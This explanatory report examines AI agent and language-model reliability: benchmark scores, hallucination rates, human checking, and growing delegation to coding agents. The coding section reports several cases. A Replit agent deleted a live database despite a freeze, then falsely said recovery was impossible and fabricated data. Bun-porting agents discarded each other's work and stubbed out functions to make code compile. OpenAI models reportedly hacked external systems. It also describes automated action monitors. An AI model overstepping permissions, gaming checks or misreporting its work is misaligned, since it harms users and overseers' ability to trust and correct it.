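Discrimination scores show the same weakness. Guessing would score 0.5, and the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75 across both tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash has the highest average accuracy, at 80%, but ties for the lowest discrimination score, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.71. An airline that let Gemini 3.5 Flash act alone whenever it seemed confident would catch few of its errors.

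Asking an agent for its confidence after the task also limits how an airline could use the answer, because the agent may already have issued a wrong refund. Agents have little reason to stop earlier, since τ-bench scores only the final state of the database. An agent that passed a difficult refund to a person would fail the task, although Pan and colleagues would count handing over a doubtful case as reliable behavior.

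### Reworded requests and broken tools

The researchers were surprised to find that agents handled technical faults well but changes of wording less well. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across the agents. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 on τ-bench, meaning its success rate fell from 60% to about 53% when customers made the same requests in different words. Several models had larger losses on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, but a web agent that reads a question slightly differently may start with a different search and end up far from the answer.

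Robustness is measured relative to an agent's normal accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku got the maximum score of 1 for robustness to reworded requests on τ-bench, even though it failed about four in five requests however they were worded.

The rewordings were not always equivalent to the originals either. GPT-4o wrote them, imitating people's typos and abbreviations. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the city.

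The good results for broken tools are less reassuring than they look. The test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, with timeouts and server errors the most common faults. But in the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the software then makes up to three recovery attempts of its own, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees an error only if all three fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls

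An agent that makes ten calls would encounter an error in about one run in five. High scores under these conditions show that agents can handle an occasional fault, but they are little evidence of how agents would handle a long outage.

### Wrong charges and refunds

Newer agents also broke far fewer rules. GPT-4o checked the records of each τ-bench run for rule violations, such as unauthorized changes to a booking or skipped identity checks. It found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's runs but only 5% of GPT-5.2's and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Reliability on this measure therefore improved by about one nine, or a tenfold drop in the violation rate, in two years. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

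The violations that still occurred were nearly as serious as before. On a scale that counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, the average was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. Because the error rate also fell tenfold, an airline could give GPT-5.5 about twelve times as many requests before its violations did as much total harm as Claude 3 Haiku's, provided that real requests resembled the test and the severity scale tracked actual harm.

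Both conditions are doubtful. The researchers did not check the judge's verdicts against human ones, leaving that for future work, so nobody knows how many wrong refunds GPT-4o missed. The severity weights are also lenient. The judge's instructions describe exposing personal information as "high" severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but the scoring formula treats those ratings as medium and gives them half weight.

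### What the overall score can show

The main finding is based on an overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but overall reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Reliability rises with accuracy. The six most accurate of the 15 agents are also the six most reliable. The rise looks small partly because of how the reliability score works. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most agents already score above 0.9 on it, so that third can hardly grow. The score also counts failing the same way every time as consistency, which raises the scores of older models.

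The overall reliability score excludes safety so that averaging can't hide rare disasters, but safety improved a great deal. On τ-bench, overall reliability rose by 0.19 between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, and would have risen by 0.24 if safety had counted equally with the other three dimensions. That is still much smaller than the 59-point gain in accuracy, but accuracy and the reliability index use different units, so comparing their slopes doesn't show which has improved more in practice.

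The airline test has only 26 tasks, so one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and the difference between five mixed tasks and six could easily be chance. Each test also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The researchers audited their GAIA scaffold before the final version and found that agents could reach the answers in a stored file or on public websites. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet, and the consistency formula would have scored those failures as perfectly consistent. The researchers fixed these faults, but another scaffold could still give the same models quite different scores.

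### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their data, two agents that both succeed about 50% of the time have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. One objection is that separate reliability measures distract developers from improving accuracy, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect models but consider it irrelevant for current ones, which are far from perfect and face harder tests as they improve.

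However, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's accuracy is a, its average outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%, so an agent that succeeds 99% of the time can't be very inconsistent. It can also earn a predictability score of 0.99 by always stating 99% confidence, even if it can't tell which tasks it will fail.

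Accuracy does not limit the other two dimensions in this way. An agent can pass 99% of neatly worded requests and still fail many messy ones. Its rare failures can be as minor as a late reply or as serious as a refund to the wrong person.

Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictable failures stop mattering once agents that act alone in high-stakes work reach three to five nines of accuracy (99.9% to 99.999%). They don't think agents built on language models are on track to get there. The best agents in the study succeed about 80% of the time, so even three nines would take a 200-fold cut in failures. Like Karpathy, the researchers expect each tenfold cut to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line extension of their reliability trend, which would reach 100% in three years.

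## Language models answering questions: how often they err and whether people notice

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question often has nothing to check the answer against, whereas an airline can check its database to see whether an agent issued the right refund. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a language model had invented. The lawyers believed the cases were real. Researchers call such plausible but false output a hallucination. The harm from hallucinations depends on how often models produce them and how often people fail to notice.

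### The undetected error rate

If a model errs with probability p and people miss a share m of its errors, the undetected error rate is

p × m

Suppose a model gets 10% of questions wrong and people miss 20% of its errors. Two answers in 100 are then wrong without anyone noticing. A successor that errs half as often does no less harm if people miss its errors twice as often:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

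This can happen even if users check as carefully as before. Suppose 1,000 answers from the old model contain 80 obvious errors, which everyone catches, and 20 plausible ones, which nobody catches. If developers eliminate 50 of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but the same 20 errors get through. If users also check less, more than 20 will get through. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that the more people trust AI, the less likely they are to catch costly mistakes.

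A model can also abstain, for example by replying "I don't know", so its accuracy and error rate can rise together. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and abstains on the rest, its successor might answer 60% correctly and 35% wrongly. The successor would make 75% more errors despite its higher accuracy.

### Thirty-two models and 4.2 million answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that pattern in models from 2020 to 2023. The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. They wanted to separate the effects of size from those of "shaping", which means training a model to follow instructions or satisfy human raters, or filtering its output. A raw model, without shaping, only continues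 text. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include nine pairs of models that differ only in shaping.

| Task | Questions | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add 24427 and 7120 | More digits to carry |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city less than 98 km from Altea | A less well-known city |
| Science | 1,544 | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human difficulty ratings |
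| Transforming information | 730 | Extract the domain from an email address | Longer text and more changes |

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that did not answer the question.

The researchers also ran two studies with people. In one, participants estimated how likely people were to fail at various questions, and the researchers used the estimates to rate difficulty from 0 to 100. The anagram "ngiotuq" (quoting) scored about 50, so participants expected about half of people to fail to unscramble it. In the other, participants judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

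### More right answers and more wrong ones

Larger and shaped models gave more correct answers, but they also abstained much less, and wrong answers replaced many of the abstentions. GPT-4 hardly ever abstained. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, though less sharply. Size alone did not reduce the share of wrong answers, which rose considerably with size among raw models. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*.

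The models did not reserve their abstentions for difficult questions either. Errors became more common as difficulty rose, but abstentions mostly did not.

The models also continued to get easy questions wrong. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions of low to medium difficulty.

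Zhou and colleagues divided each task into 30 levels of difficulty, which leaves about 51 science questions per level. By the rule of three, even a perfect score on 51 questions would show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%. Asking each question in 15 wordings adds less evidence than asking 15 different questions would.

Shaping made models less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. A model could answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly but fail on "Add 3913 and 92".

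### What the human checkers missed

People could make up for a model's errors on easy questions if they reliably caught them. Zhou and colleagues found both few errors and good checking only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. These answers are simple to verify; for example, anyone can check whether the letters of "quoting" match the puzzle. On the other tasks, participants accepted too many wrong answers at every level of difficulty.

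Futurism reports that participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time. That range may include correct answers they rejected, so it can't be read as the share of errors they missed.

Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to them. If people miss 30% of errors at every difficulty, and the model's error rate rises from 20% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, undetected errors rise from 6% to 18% of answers.

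Wout Schellaert, another of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution. The evidence for this is stronger for ordinary users than for experts, because most participants were non-experts whom the researchers recruited online and paid £9 an hour. A pharmacist checking a list of drugs, for example, knows more about the subject and has more to lose from a mistake.

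### Did the models really become less reliable?

The paper's title is easy to misread, because the newer models were right more often and gave steadier answers. Whether they were also less useful depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points, a model's average score is

share right − L × share wrong

In the example above, the successor gave 20 percentage points more right answers and 15 points more wrong ones. It is the better model if L is below 20/15, or about 1.3. It is therefore a better choice for finding party ideas but a worse one for looking up a drug dose.

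The raw models were also less prudent than their abstention statistics suggest. Many of their abstentions were stray text that nobody could read as an answer, such as another sum written in response to a sum, which does not show that a model recognized the limits of its ability. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger share of the shaped models' abstentions were admissions of ignorance, which they welcomed, but there were too few of these to offset the overall fall in abstentions.

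Other objections concern the age of the models and the choice of tasks. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll notes that *Nature* received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. By the time it was published, OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Haya Coll tried some of the paper's examples on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objects that anagrams, sums and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use the models for them. The criticism is fair for those three tasks, but models also failed easy questions in science and in transforming information, which are closer to ordinary use.

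In a follow-up, Zhou and colleagues tried o1-preview and three other newer models. O1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard questions, OpenAI's o1 models reasoned for more than 100 seconds and then gave a wrong answer. These examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that the same kinds of failure still occurred, but not how often.

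### Tests that reward guessing

One explanation for why models rarely abstain is that most tests give no credit for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam where a blank answer scores the same as a wrong one. On such an exam, a student with even a 10% chance of being right should guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an answer has a probability q of being right, guessing earns an average of q − (1 − q) × L. That is better than the zero points for abstaining only if

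q > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 points and to 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues review ten influential tests and find that nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may grade "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. To show how this scoring affects a ranking, they gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, a test of often obscure facts, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to guess when unsure.

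| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy but makes nearly four times as many errors. Under the scoring formula above, it is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

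GPT-5-mini was also fairly good at choosing when to abstain. About 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. It separated good answers from bad better than most agents did when they rated their own success on customer-service tasks.

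This experiment shows that accuracy scores favor guessing and that instructions can change how often a model guesses. It doesn't show how much the scores influenced the models' training. GPT-5-mini is newer than o4-mini, so OpenAI evidently produced a model that abstains more despite the incentive. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI at the time of the first version, and a developer has an interest in blaming the field's tests. The arithmetic is still sound.

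### Why models have false answers to give

Scoring explains why models guess, but not why their guesses are so often false. Kalai and colleagues look for that second explanation in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn the pattern behind some facts, such as the spelling of plurals, but other facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 200/1,000, or 20%, of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model trained on the text can only guess those dates, and each guess has a one-in-365 chance of being right. If the model states birthdays as often as the text does, it will get about 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors.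 It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text names every capital many times.

The mathematical result applies to models that have only been through pretraining. A finished product can abstain or look up the birthday. Developers therefore have to correct hallucination after pretraining, but the tests give them little reason to do so by having the model abstain.

### Confidence after tuning

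Pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities well calibrated. If the model gives a group of outputs too much probability, scaling those probabilities down improves its predictions, so training pushes the model toward that correction.

In later tuning, developers instead train the model to produce the kind of answer that raters prefer in comparisons. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, so a model can learn to sound certain whether or not it is right. The usual evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), which Kalai and colleagues cite to show that pretrained models are well calibrated and Zhou and colleagues cite to show that tuning on human feedback ruins calibration. The report covers one developer's model from 2023, so it can't establish how much calibration today's models lose in tuning.

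Poor calibration makes a confidence threshold unsafe. Suppose a company publishes any answer the model gives with at least 90% confidence, and 1,000 answers are at exactly 90%. If the model is well calibrated, about 100 of them are wrong. If only 75% are right, 250 are wrong, and the company can't detect the extra errors from the confidence figures.

Overconfidence was still common in February 2026. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be three times the credit for a right one. On SimpleQA, all four scored below zero, the score for declining every question, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

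### What newer models get wrong

The same experiment gives fairly recent error rates. Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models from the second half of 2025 on SimpleQA without mentioning a penalty for wrong answers, then scored the results with and without one. The difference between the two scores is the error rate, to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
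| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Zhou and colleagues' finding that wrong answers replace abstentions therefore no longer holds for every leading model. Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer a third of the questions, while Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly all of them. Accuracy is still a poor measure of how often a model errs, since GPT-5's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than Claude's, but its share of wrong answers was also 14 points higher.

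Another test that penalized wrong answers gave similarly weak results. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 questions in *AA-Omniscience* and scored them from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. The best model in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

These error rates are much higher than users would see on everyday questions. SimpleQA includes questions such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, which a chatbot with web search can look up. Kalai and colleagues say hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

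Models also remain sensitive to wording. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, made subtle changes to the instructions they gave 46 models, and performance fell by up to 61.8%, though a typical model would lose less.

The newer error rates don't measure whether people would notice the errors. In the SimpleQA experiment, another model graded the answers. If, for example, users missed 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 25% of GPT-5's, they would miss about 11 errors per 100 questions with either model, even though GPT-5 makes over 50% more errors. Zhou and colleagues' warning about human checkers may therefore still apply, but the evidence for it comes from models from 2023 and earlier.

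### Errors that change and errors that repeat

A user can sometimes expose a guess by asking more than one chatbot the same question. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but anyone who compared the answers would have become suspicious.

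The researchers tested a simple version of this check on SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

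The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, possibly because Claude had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. The check also removed some right answers for every model, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

Whether such checks will keep working depends on whether the errors of better models vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

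error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that repeats, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability a, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Its average score is a, which falls short of a perfect score by 1 − a, so

bias² = (1 − a)², variance = a(1 − a)

The two add up to the error rate, 1 − a. Both customer-service agents complete 80% of requests, but variance makes up 80% of the error for the agent that can fail on any request and none of it for the agent that always fails on the same fifth.

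Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family science, general-knowledge and coding tasks, usually repeating each task at least 30 times. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. It also made up a larger share in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although the two groups were similarly accurate. The second comparison is stronger evidence because differences in question difficulty can't explain the result.

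The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and more randomly on the hardest ones, but the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when the variance itself falls. If a model's chance of getting each question right rises from 50% to 90%, variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but its share of the error rises from 50% to 90%. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes this point with a model whose errors are tiny but almost all random, which the measure would rate as highly incoherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that some of the results could be explained by something unrelated to the models being tested, so they can't support conclusions about those models.

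Averaging answers, like voting on them, reduces only random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same.

Other work suggests that repeated errors matter most once a model is nearly always right. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that capable models failed systematically on certain variants of school math problems. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones, so a doctor who checked one model's answer against another's would have taken their agreement as confirmation.

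Suppose a model gets 10% of answers wrong, and four in five of these errors change when a user asks again. Asking again exposes those errors, but the remaining errors, 2% of all answers, are the same every time, so a user who relies on this check will miss all of them.

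## Coding agents with access to live systems: how fast delegation has grown

A coding agent runs commands on the systems it works on, so its mistakes can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only when someone acts on it. People have also delegated the most to AI in software, so that field provides the best evidence on how fast the number of actions (N) is growing and what determines the cost per error (C).

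### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a press account reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin put the project under a freeze, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database despite the freeze, this instruction and, according to SFist (2025), another to show him every proposed change before making it.

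The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide said users could roll a project back to an earlier checkpoint, and that this would also undo changes to the database. Replit did recover the data. Lemkin says the agent also fabricated reports and user data. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's account of its own behavior is generated text like any other, so it doesn't establish why the agent ran the command.

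The freeze was only an instruction, which makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agent still had write access to the live database, and taking that access away would have prevented the deletion. Lemkin also had good reason to doubt that instructions would hold. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which he complained that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". He had already complained of overwritten code and invented data, yet he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware. Replit's chief executive apologized, and Geeks Around Globe reports that the company responded by separating databases and making rollback safer.

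### Half a million lines in 11 days

A smaller accident happened in May 2026, during one of the largest coding jobs anyone has given to agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. He wanted to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and he estimated that a small team would need a year. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents running Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days.

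About two minutes after Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448 files, one ran a command that shelves unfinished changes, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. The agents shared one copy of the code, so each command could disturb or destroy the others' work. Like Lemkin, Sumner responded by telling the agents not to use those commands. He also divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

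Later he decided that the tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", because some of them start thousands of processes or write gigabytes to disk. He had the operating system limit the memory and processing power they could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

In both cases an agent ran a destructive command that nobody wanted. Sumner's agents had been working for only two minutes, on a copy that no customer used, and he was watching. Each error therefore did very little harm, even though his agents were far more active than Lemkin's.

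At their peak, the Claude agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added more than a million lines, and a person reading 500 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to review it. Sumner read some of the output, but he relied mainly on having at least two other Claude agents look for faults in each change and on requiring the code to pass Bun's existing test suite of a million checks. The tests matter more as a safeguard because they don't share Claude's blind spots. At one stage, the agents were told to get the code to compile and took this as permission to replace functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders.

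Sumner himself reported the speed and size of the port. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

### How much people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed figures on everyday delegation. It measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over the period. But the duration that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

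By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turn approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that approval is becoming less common over time. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Monitoring may work as well as approval for slow mistakes, such as an hour spent on the wrong design. It does little to prevent a deletion that takes one second, because the user sees the command only after it has run. The study doesn't measure accidents,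 so it can't show whether monitoring is as safe as approving each action.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for about half of them. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions on a job would take about four irreversible ones. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

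Claude made these classifications. Anthropic's staff checked them and found that it sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Some of the actions may also have been tests with no real consequences.

Delegation seems to be growing quickly. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week using it.

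### Thirty thousand agents at once

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

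About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. They and other research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month.

The blocking rate differs from the error rate because it includes harmless actions that the monitor stopped by mistake and leaves out harmful ones that looked normal. A second automatic system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every 1,000, and passes about 50 cases to human reviewers. On those figures, reviewers see no more than about one transcript in a million.

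All of this is self-reported, but it is still the clearest picture available of N at a company that delegates heavily. It shows that almost all of the company's checking before an action takes effect is now automatic.

### Twice as many changes, and more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures both output and errors across a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis, which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

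| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though not all of the increase is due to AI. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The cause of the increase makes no difference to total harm. The company's total output rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more people were submitting changes.

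The researchers' main measure of errors is the revert, a pull request that undoes an earlier one. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests but became more numerous. In a model that follows each developer over time, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell by about a fifth. If the share fell by that much across the whole company, total reverts rose to about 2.4 times their earlier level. They would have risen to 3.1 times that level if the share had stayed flat.

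By this measure the company did not meet the growth condition. To keep the number of reverts level while output tripled, it needed to cut the share of changes that were reverted by about two-thirds. But it may well consider the extra reverts acceptable in exchange for three times as many changes.

### What a revert leaves out

A revert shows that somebody noticed a problem and decided that undoing the change was the best response, but not how much damage the change did first. Reverting a misaligned button counts the same as reverting a bug that charged customers twice. Some reverts don't correct errors, for example when a manager postpones a launch.

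Developers also handle many faults by writing a correction instead of undoing the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, growing faster than pull requests overall. AI may have been introducing more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones. To look for signs of the first explanation, He and colleagues examined what developers did in the week after merging AI-written code. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but their likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

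The larger problem is that developers revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share with faults rises to 8% and developers notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault has tripled from 2% to 6%.

The company's code reviews give some reason for concern. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. AI tools reviewed many of these, but the study doesn't measure how many faults such tools catch. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they regard the company as an unusually favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

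Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with them was typically eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. The drop for changes with no trace of AI suggests that reviewers were overstretched, although fewer comments could also mean that the code needed less correction.

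### Making each error cheaper

Error rates depend largely on the model, which most companies can't change. They can change what an error costs.

One way to limit the damage an agent can do is to keep test data and live data apart. If an agent deletes a copy of a database, the owner loses only the minutes needed to make another. The drawbacks are that some bugs appear only with real data and that somebody has to move finished work to the live system.

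Another safeguard is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, which engineers call least privilege. An agent that writes sales reports needs to read the database but not to change it. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority "as if it were an untrusted service account". They want separate software that the agent can't override to enforce the limits. Restricting permissions slows work down whenever an agent needs access that nobody foresaw. Permissions on paper also don't cap the harm, since agents acted outside their authorized scope in 2026. For example, OpenAI's models hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an incident mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

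Staged release limits how many people a bad change can reach. Suppose that a company gives each new version to 1% of users first, and that 90% of serious faults show up at that stage. The faults it catches harm 1% of users and the rest harm everyone, so the average harm falls to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 11%

of what it would have been. That is worth almost one nine of reliability. Making the first group smaller would add very little, because nearly all the remaining harm comes from faults that nobody notices in time. Bun's developers put the Rust version out first as a "canary", an early release for users who choose to install it, according to Willison (2026). He also found signs of it inside Claude Code, which would mean that it was already running on millions of devices.

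Backups turn a permanent loss into a temporary one. If an agent wipes a database at a random moment, the owner loses on average half the time between backups. Take a shop that receives 100 orders an hour, pays $20 to reconstruct each lost order, and loses $500 for every hour it is offline. Restoring the database takes two hours. With a backup every 24 hours, a deletion costs

12 × 100 × $20 + 2 × $500 = $25,000

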